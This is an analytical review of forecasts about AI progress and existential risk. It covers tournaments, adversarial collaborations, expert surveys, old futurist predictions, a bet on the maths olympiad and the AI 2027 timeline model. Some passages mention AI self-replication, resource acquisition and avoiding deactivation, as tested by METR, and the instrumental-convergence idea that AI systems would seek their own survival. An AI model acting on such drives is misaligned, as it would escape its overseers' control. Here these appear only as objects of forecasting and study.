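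The climate results also count against a simple version of the explanation, in which a general attachment to the status quo drove the forecasts. That attachment should have made the superforecasters underestimate progress in both AI and climate technology, but the same people who underestimated AI overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture.

The explanation is more plausible for the superforecasters' long-range economic forecasts. World output has never grown by 15% in a year, so a forecaster who relies on that record will give such growth a very low probability. When analysts put the superforecasters' predictions about computing prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's biological anchors model, the result was a 35% chance that someone could afford to train transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly about 15% growth, the superforecasters gave it a 3.75% chance, about a ninth as high.

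The two figures measure slightly different things, and the superforecasters may have had good reasons to reject Cotra's model. Still, the gap suggests that they gave little weight to a theory-led argument that starts from computing power. It is too early to know whether this was an error, because 2070 is decades away. The resolved benchmark questions can't settle it, because a rise in MATH scores from 50% to 95% is by itself weak evidence about economic growth.

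### What near-term accuracy says about extinction

The tournament's organisers hoped to use near-term questions to learn whose views on extinction to trust. But participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of each long-term risk. Those who gave high estimates of the risk from AI were about as accurate as those who gave low ones.

This finding doesn't show that accuracy on AI questions is irrelevant. Thirty-eight questions are too few to tell skill from luck reliably, and only a few of them were about AI. Someone who understood AI very well but knew nothing about hydrogen could have earned a mediocre score.

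It is possible to look at the four AI outcomes alone and ask how far they should shift our trust. For each, we can divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters'. If the four outcomes were independent, we would multiply the ratios:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

By Bayes' theorem, someone who began with equal trust in the two groups' views of AI progress should then favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the four outcomes may be so closely related that they are closer to one piece of evidence than four, and the ratio would then be only about 3 to 1. The calculation also assumes that each group held one fixed view, and it leaves out everything else we know about the groups.

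Agreeing with the experts about AI progress wouldn't settle the superforecasters' disagreement with them about extinction. A forecaster also has to judge whether advanced AI would try to harm people, whether it could succeed, and whether anyone would stop it. The superforecasters said that if AGI or transformative AI arrived by 2070, their 0.38% estimate of extinction by 2100 would more than quadruple. Four or five times 0.38% is between 1.5% and 1.9%, still well below the experts' 3%, which already allows for the chance that no such AI arrives.

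In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute found an even wider split among 22 people chosen for their disagreement about AI. One side put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. Benchmark scores are unlikely to close a gap that large, because people can agree on how capable AI systems will become and still disagree about what such systems would do.

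The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%, though the experts' figure is the median of only five people's forecasts. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.1 to one (0.99 to 0.91).

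## Surveys and structured disagreements about AI

Tournament scores show little about how people reasoned, so some researchers have asked forecasters why they hold their views on AI and what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger, Tetlock and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week debate that the Forecasting Research Institute held for this purpose in April and May 2023.

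### Two groups chosen to disagree

The debate was an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work out together what evidence would bring them closer. Eleven participants were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and eleven were concerned that it might. The study defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or any collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or almost no economy, for at least a million years.

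The organisers found the sceptics among participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The organisers expected all of them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some members of this group.

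The sceptics read essays on AI risk, and most of them questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and tried to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
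|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even at the end, the most worried sceptic gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI that spring, and another to learning more about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

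Such projects often don't change people's beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had tried the method whether it had changed their own or their opponent's mind. About 34% said it had, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap, since each side could list most of the other's best arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics, when summarising the case for concern, left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own first argument was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Both sides multiplied probabilities along a chain, as Carlsmith did with his six premises, and each side's chain made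 the other's outcome look unlikely.

### The search for a deciding question

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 events that might change people's minds, nearly all of which would happen before 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

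The researchers measured an event's importance by how much uncertainty a forecaster should expect to lose on learning whether it had happened. If p is her probability of catastrophe, her uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log (1 − p)

which is zero when she is certain and greatest at 50%. Suppose she puts catastrophe at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happened she would say 6.2%, and if it didn't she would say 29.7%. She should expect to lose

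H(0.25) − [0.2 × H(0.062) + 0.8 × H(0.297)]

or about 5% of her initial uncertainty. At least half of the concerned participants had a question about that informative to them. At least half of the sceptics had one that would remove nearly 10% of theirs, though they had much less uncertainty to begin with.

The sceptics would learn most from whether, by 2030, superforecasters had raised their median estimate of extinction from AI to at least 5%. The concerned group would learn most from whether three of five named researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) had halved their estimates of catastrophe by then. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the second question said the answer would make no difference to them. The apparent difference in reasoning between the groups may therefore partly be a difference in whom they trust.

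The question most likely to bring the groups together concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation without human help. The researchers illustrate its effect with a pair of participants under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If testers found these abilities, Yael would become more worried and Blake would hardly move, so the gap would widen to 30.3 points. If they didn't, it would narrow to 19.2. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22.2% chance of such a finding, which makes the expected gap

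0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

This is about one point less than the original gap. Rosenberg and colleagues reported a 5.35% reduction, using a logarithmic measure of disagreement.

Some of the other 95% follows from arithmetic, so worldview and reasoning style need not explain all of it. A forecaster's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. A sceptic who says 0.1% can't also see more than a 10% chance of later saying 1%, because that alone would put her average above 0.1%. She therefore can't expect the answer to any one question to move her estimate far. The researchers also examined events one at a time, and several surprises together might explain more of the gap.

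The answers to some much-discussed questions would not change the risk estimate of the median member of either group. These questions included whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before their release.

The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance of explosive growth, meaning that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the median sceptic gave it 2%. Participants also disagreed about whether such growth would make catastrophe more likely. Ten of the 22 thought it would, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no effect. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought that AI useful enough to cause such growth would also be dangerous. Even a forecaster who prefers to wait for evidence needs some theory of how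 AI works to interpret this growth.

### Theoretical arguments and precedents

The researchers concluded that the groups' disagreement went beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps were very useful for forecasting. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight. This difference resembles Steinhardt's contrast between engineers and philosophers.

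People's reasoning style shows more clearly in what they say would change their forecast than in the label they choose for themselves, and here the answers fit the researchers' description. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If there were a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, and the median sceptic's would stay the same. However, a panel chosen by the concerned side was to decide whether a solution counted, so the sceptics' answer may reflect distrust of the panel more than distrust of theory.

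Both groups also used precedents, but from different reference classes. The sceptics used the record of slow change, while the concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. Some of the concerned participants extrapolated recent trends in computing power. The sceptics also argued from causes, saying that killing everyone would be hard and that a dangerous AI would need advanced robots. The study therefore compares two groups that both combined theory with experience, though the concerned group relied more on theory.

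Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about whether this was a difference in style. One argued that it would be a real difference in worldview only if the concerned group also trusted long arguments on other subjects, and that trusting them only on AI risk might just be special pleading.

Another reader suggested that forecasters' reasoning styles result from their conclusions. People who expect a break with history have to explain why it will happen, which takes several steps, whereas people who expect continuity can point to the historical record. A third reader agreed that this was probably the explanation but said it doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable.

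Researchers could test these ideas by giving the same 22 people questions on other subjects, such as a new currency or an untried medical treatment. If the concerned participants relied on theory there too, and the sceptics on precedent, the two groups would differ in reasoning style. The Forecasting Research Institute lists this among its open questions, along with whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately.

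### Slow change and the next thousand years

Much of the disagreement concerned when AI would cause harm. Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

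The sceptics had several reasons to expect such a long delay. A few important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and robots might lag behind software. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic put the chance of this being the situation in 2100 at about 20%, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

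The researchers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being.

| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each is a separate median.)

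Over the thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of such an outcome at about 40% and the sceptics at about 30%. These estimates are surprisingly close, given that the groups' estimates of catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 150. A belief that the world usually changes slowly would explain why the sceptics spread their probability over centuries, while the concerned group put nearly all of theirs before 2100. If the groups differ in reasoning style, the difference seems to affect how fast they expect change more than whether they think AI is dangerous.

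However, the agreement is partly due to the breadth of the list. The median concerned participant put the chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 at 12%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.02%. Answers about the year 3023 must also be very rough, and many participants stressed that they had little confidence in forecasts over such long periods.

### AI as a tool or an agent

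Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find the sources of their disagreement. Their answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. According to the summary in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the first group gave low probabilities of catastrophe and the second gave high ones.

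Many of the experts were skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Field found that the people least familiar with safety concepts were the least concerned about catastrophe.

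One explanation is that learning about the arguments makes people worry. Another is that people who already worry are more likely to read about the subject, while someone who sees AI as a tool may find little reason to. A single survey can't separate these explanations. The adversarial collaboration is some evidence against the first, because its sceptics studied the arguments for weeks and their median estimate rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. But the sceptics already had settled views, so researchers new to the arguments might react differently.

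Field's clusters don't correspond to theory-led and experience-led reasoning. "AI is a tool" and "AI is an agent" are both general ideas from which a hedgehog could deduce a forecast, but someone could also reach either from experience, by studying how software has behaved so far or how recent AI systems behave when unsupervised. To learn which kind of reasoning the experts used, Field would have had to ask how they came to see AI as they do.

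### A panel that answers every month

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces a much larger project that the Forecasting Research Institute now runs. The panel (LEAP) is to survey AI experts, superforecasters and the general public every month for three years, collecting written reasons as well as probabilities. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covered AI in science and surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

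Repeated surveys let researchers see how people revise their forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project, these revisions were a better indicator of accuracy than forecasters' descriptions of their own style. If someone justifies a forecast with a trend and the trend changes, her later answers will show whether she changes her mind.

The panel's eighth wave, in 2026, included a question about when AGI would arrive. The AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most panellists had to agree that AGI existed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters'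 median was 2047.

It would be easy to read 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, but they gave that date on the assumption that AGI would arrive this century. Without the assumption, their chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and by 2065 it is about 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. The date with even odds is therefore somewhere around 2057. (This is approximate, because it multiplies medians from separate answers.)

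The superforecasters also expected faster progress on one near-term question. They thought AI would reach an 80% success rate by 2028 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, while the experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. In the persuasion tournament, by contrast, AI experts had expected more from AI than superforecasters did.

The reversal could have arisen because the two studies recruited different experts, with LEAP's including many economists and policy researchers. The superforecasters may also have extended a steep trend that METR had been publishing, or learned from how inaccurate earlier forecasts had been. Whatever the cause, it isn't safe to assume that superforecasters expect little change from AI.

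The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent benchmark scores that the median expert is still substantially underestimating AI progress. This early result agrees with Steinhardt's contests and the persuasion tournament, though benchmarks are the easiest part of AI progress to score.

Readers can easily misinterpret a forecast, as happened with one LEAP question. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of panellists would eventually pick each description as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as if they were probabilities of the scenarios. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects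 20% of the others to call it rapid, should answer 20% for rapid progress even though she thinks it has no chance of happening. The institute revised its report after the criticism, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

### How wording moves the dates

Small changes in wording have produced much larger differences than those between experts and superforecasters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. The respondents were 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

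Some survey respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence". Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, or "full automation of labour". Both questions were about what would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopted it. In the combined forecasts, the probability reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

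An occupation seems to be a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If the researchers had been consistent as a group, they would have put the chance of full automation by 2047 at about 50% or higher. The earlier surveys, in 2016 and 2022, also found gaps of more than sixty years.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Respondents may think of occupations as including physical work, or may have considered adoption despite the instructions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated.

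That last difference may affect how people reason. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may judge each job separately and notice obstacles, while someone who reads only about "every task" may rely on a general idea of where AI is heading. If so, the same person could reason differently depending on the question. The survey wasn't designed to test this, and an experiment would have to vary the examples while keeping the definition the same.

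The questions also differed in whether they asked for years or probabilities. Half of the researchers gave the number of years until the chance of a milestone reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34. Nobody knows which wording produces more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts gives the two equal weight.

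Answers can also shift quickly even when the wording stays the same. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, then moved to 2047 in 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 moved later. Most of these tasks were already forecast to be only a few years away, so their dates had less room to move. Still, the contrast suggests that the researchers changed their general impression of AI more than their estimates for particular tasks.

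AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, with a median forecast of 2042. The results were nearly two years old by then, a long delay for a forecast that had recently moved by 13 years in a single year.

### What stated reasons can reveal

Stated reasons can show what kind of claim people disagree about. *Why They Disagree* divides each side's case in AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. It traces the dispute over existential risk mainly to causal premises, such as whether people can design a complex system to behave as they intend. Two people who share values and agree on the facts can therefore still make opposite forecasts, and more data about today's systems may not resolve their disagreement.

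The way these groups formed makes it hard to tell whether a reasoning style leads to a particular forecast. Superforecasters earned their title on questions with short deadlines, in tournaments that taught many of them to start from base rates. Many AI safety researchers chose their field because theoretical arguments had persuaded them that AI was dangerous. Comparing the two groups will therefore link theoretical reasoning with concern and reasoning from precedent with scepticism, even if there is no such link among people in general. Some sceptics in the adversarial collaboration did argue from theory, for example that AI would need fundamental breakthroughs before it could cause extinction. But the organisers chose sceptics partly for the quality of their explanations, so the study can't show how less articulate sceptics think.

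People may also reach a forecast first and find reasons for it afterwards. A researcher might absorb a sense of danger from her colleagues, write down 20%, and then sincerely explain it with the argument they use. Rosenberg and colleagues raise this possibility because long debate moved their participants so little and because each group would learn so much if its own peers changed their minds.

People find it harder to give a ready-made reason when asked what would change their forecast, because the answer commits them to a number in advance. But they don't always keep such commitments. Tetlock's hedgehogs revised their beliefs far too little when their predictions failed, and a sceptic who now says that a METR finding would raise her estimate tenfold may decide in 2030 that the test was flawed.

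An experiment could avoid both problems. Researchers could randomly assign some forecasters to find past cases before answering a question about AI, and others to write out a causal argument first. If the groups then gave different probabilities, the difference would come from how they reasoned rather than who they were.

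## Public predictions about AI checked against events

Without an experiment that assigns reasoning styles, researchers can study past predictions that people published with their reasons. Many of these predictions were too vague to check, and the people who checked the rest often had to decide for themselves what counted as correct.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had gathered from publications since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range. If it came from a group of experts, he used their median answer, so a survey counted as much as one journalist's guess.

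The database also recorded how people had reached their predictions, with categories that included causal models, extrapolated trends, the outside view, philosophical arguments and plain authority. One common argument was that human-level AI would arrive once computers could do as many operations a second as the brain. Armstrong and Sotala objected that this holds only if steady effort, which they called "grind", is enough to build AI. If new insights are also needed, nobody can predict the date from computer speeds alone. Many predictors never explained why they thought such insights were unnecessary.

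The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The data better supported the joke that AI is always about twenty years away, since 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones placed it 16 to 25 years ahead.

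The paper became known for concluding that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this conclusion rested on a misread spreadsheet column. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that Armstrong and Sotala took the column to mean "this person is an expert", when it almost certainly meant "this prediction relies on expert authority". An expert who gave an argument or a model therefore counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting rapid technological progress, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

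An accidental comparison showed that predictions relying on unexplained expert judgement gave similar dates to a mixture of all the others. Grace points out that the same person often explained a prediction on one occasion and not on another, so we can learn little from the comparison about how people reasoned or whether giving reasons makes a difference.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them, using an edited version of the data.

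| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they seem to differ. People who think AGI is close have more reason to work on it, so the first row may reflect who enters the field more than what they learn there.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions whose dates had passed looked much like the rest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only predictions with fairly near dates could have failed by 2012.

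### A philosopher who did well for his time

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) studied five cases in detail instead of tallying predicted dates. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement. The predictions from the Dartmouth conference and those of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, two of the five cases, make a useful contrast.

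The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. They were far too optimistic, even though they knew more about computers than almost anyone.

Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, compared AI research to alchemy in 1965. He argued, largely on philosophical grounds, that people grasp a situation as a whole and ignore what is irrelevant without following explicit rules, so programs built on such rules would get stuck on tasks that people find easy. He also noticed that in the field's short history, quick success on simple problems had repeatedly been followed by disappointment on harder ones. His criticism held up well for its time, because rule-based programs struggled with language and common sense for decades.

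He was less successful on chess. He had scorned the programs of his day, and he lost to one in 1967. His theory was also about AI built from rules that researchers wrote themselves, and much of his argument no longer applied once they began training systems on examples. A theory about a method's limits gives good forecasts only while people keep using that method.

### Luu's futurists

Dan Luu, a software engineer, took a broader sample in 2022. He chose people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough to check (*Dan Luu on futurist predictions*), and added some people from outside the list for comparison (*Futurist predictions*). The table gives some of his verdicts. The figure for Kurzweil comes from the summary in *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*.

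| Predictor | Correct | Main method, according to Luu |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | 7% | Exponential trends |
| Alvin Toffler | Mostly too vague to score | Assuming that current exponential progress must continue |
| Steve Yegge | 50% | Deep knowledge of the software industry |
| Bryan Caplan | 100% | Betting against other people's bad predictions |

Luu found that forecasters who knew a subject in detail tended to be more accurate. Kurzweil and Toffler mostly applied one idea, exponential progress, to everything, as hedgehogs do. Their reasoning was still experience-led in that it started from past growth. Luu thought Toffler often declared a trend important just before it stopped. Formulas that extended trends did well in Tetlock's study, but each formula predicted a quantity from its own past values, whereas Kurzweil also used trends in computing to predict how people would live.

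Caplan, the economist who thought Tetlock had been unfair to experts, got everything right by making very conservative predictions. That takes some good judgement, but a hit rate doesn't measure how hard the predictions were. Someone who makes twenty independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, has about a 36% chance of getting them all right.

Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate, twelve times the share Luu found. They judged overlapping sets of predictions against the same history, so most of the gap must come from which predictions they chose and what they counted as correct. Luu also disagreed with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who thought other people's assessments showed that Kurzweil's record was fine or at worst mediocre.

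Karnofsky is generally kinder to futurists. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, he considers predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and concludes that the writers were fallible but not guessing blindly. He admits that there is no clear benchmark for a good record, and that others might read the same predictions differently.

Using several graders can reduce this problem. Open Philanthropy describes how Richard Albright had eight experts independently grade 100 technology predictions from the book *The Year 2000* on a five-point scale. With a panel, readers can at least see how often the graders disagree. But most of these futurists never stated probabilities, so nobody can calculate Brier scores for them, even with a panel.

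### The olympiad bet

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a near-term question on which their views of AI progress led to different predictions. They chose whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

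Christiano had looked up past problems and medal thresholds. He expected AI to fail on the hardest problem each year, and gave it only a 4% chance of solving one. He put the chance of gold higher because a contestant can sometimes win it with four of the six problems, some types of problem, such as geometry, suit computers, and a system with four attempts might get an unusually easy set. Yudkowsky had spent less time on the question and said he would need to look into it before going higher. He based his number on a general view that AI abilities are hard to predict and may arrive suddenly.

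In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced systems that had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. The bet's wording was somewhat unclear, because Yudkowsky had referred to an ability that existed by the end of 2025 and Christiano to a system built before the olympiad. Christiano explained why he preferred his version in a prediction market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market later resolved to yes, and he confirmed the result.

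Yudkowsky won, but by Bayes' theorem his win should change few minds. Yudkowsky gave the event twice the probability that Christiano did, so the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view should double. Someone who began with equal trust in the two should now trust Yudkowsky's view at 2 to 1, or 67%. Someone who was 90% confident in Christiano's should still be 82% confident in it. If no system had won gold, the odds would have moved the other way by a factor of

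0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1

and the person who began at 50% would have ended at 52% for Christiano.

A long series of such bets would be needed to settle the matter. Measured in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds, Yudkowsky gains 1 bit from a yes and loses 0.13 from a no. If his 16% is the correct probability, his average gain per question is

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits

and it would take nearly 90 independent questions like this to build up odds of 20 to 1. Both men also thought gold unlikely. Christiano's 8% was close to the AI experts' median in the persuasion tournament, and someone who had said 80% would have earned more than twice as much credit against him as Yudkowsky did.

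The bet was also a loose test of their theories. Christiano expected gold to raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Combined with his 8% forecast for gold, those numbers imply that he gave gold about a 13% chance if a sudden takeoff was coming and a 6% chance if it wasn't. He warned that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in heavily funded areas, because companies had invested little in machine theorem proving. Several readers doubted that a few hours' thought about olympiad problems justified even doubling the odds.

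### How AI 2027 projected a date

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, combined a measured trend with a theory about how it would change. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the leading AI company in early 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. A separate forecast by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic supported the first step, the arrival of what they called a "superhuman coder".

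The forecasters' simpler model used METR's "time horizon". METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI system completes with a given success rate. A system with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 15 minutes. The best systems in early 2025 had roughly that horizon, and the model assumed it would initially double every 4.5 months. Each forecaster chose the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need and calculated when the trend would reach it.

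They gave about 40% probability to ordinary exponential growth and about 40% to a faster kind, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Under the faster kind, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

which never exceeds 45 months, however large n is. The next table, which takes a working year as 2,000 hours, shows what this does to the forecast before other adjustments.

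| Required horizon | Doublings needed | If doubling time is constant | If each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's requirement was 80 times as demanding as Jurkovic's. This adds 28 months to the wait if every doubling takes the same time, but only eight months if each doubling is faster than the last.

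The forecasters expected doublings to get shorter, partly for a theoretical reason. They thought that someone who can do a one-month project needs few extra skills to do a two-month one, while going from one day to two takes more. They also pointed to METR's finding that progress had been faster since 2024. They added a speed-up to both kinds of growth to account for AI systems helping with AI research, so even the "exponential" version grew faster than an exponential.

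### titotal's critique and the reply

*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the blogger and computational physicist titotal, examines AI 2027's code. One of its objections is that the curve reaches infinity at a fixed time, the 45-month limit, so the starting point hardly matters. When a Reddit user changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The 10% figure was therefore one of the most important numbers in the model, yet the original version included no uncertainty about it.

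titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2022 had gone at about 0.6 times the reference speed, compared with 1.1 times in 2025. But Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. When titotal drew the projected curve through past years, it did not match METR's data well.

titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points, and they fit almost equally well. But one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a horizon of a few months. Choosing between them therefore required theory, and titotal thought the theory was weak. For instance, AI systems learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of hour-long ones.

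The forecasters preferred a second, more complicated model, which began with a curve fitted to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks. titotal found that the model's simulation didn't use the curve, but instead used each forecaster's own estimate of when AI would reach the required score. Lifland said that the curve had informed those estimates.

Lifland checked the critique for errors before it appeared and accepted several points. He dropped one argument for faster growth, added uncertainty to the 10% figure, and agreed that a widely shared graph did not represent the model. He still thought the model was the least bad one available, and that publishing a flawed model lets others find the flaws and build something better. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* partly supports his position, arguing that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The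 practical value of flawed models* defends such modelling in general but also expresses doubt about faster-than-exponential growth.

titotal's critique does not show that progress will be slow. It shows that the early dates owed more to the assumption about shrinking doublings than to METR's measurements. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the same forecast, took more of an outside view, asking what practical problems might slow things down however AI improves. It expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long.

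According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland chose 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. He now thinks the later date looks more accurate. Tetlock's hedgehogs rarely adjusted their forecasts this way for the chance that their theory was wrong.

### Grading the scenario

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* estimates that measurable progress went at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule.

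The predictions' accuracy varied by measure. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than the scenario predicted a company would reach that value. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a reader's review, called this forecast remarkably close because it credited the model that scored 74.5% with 80%, and a later model with 82%. These were probably scores that companies get when they let a model make several attempts.

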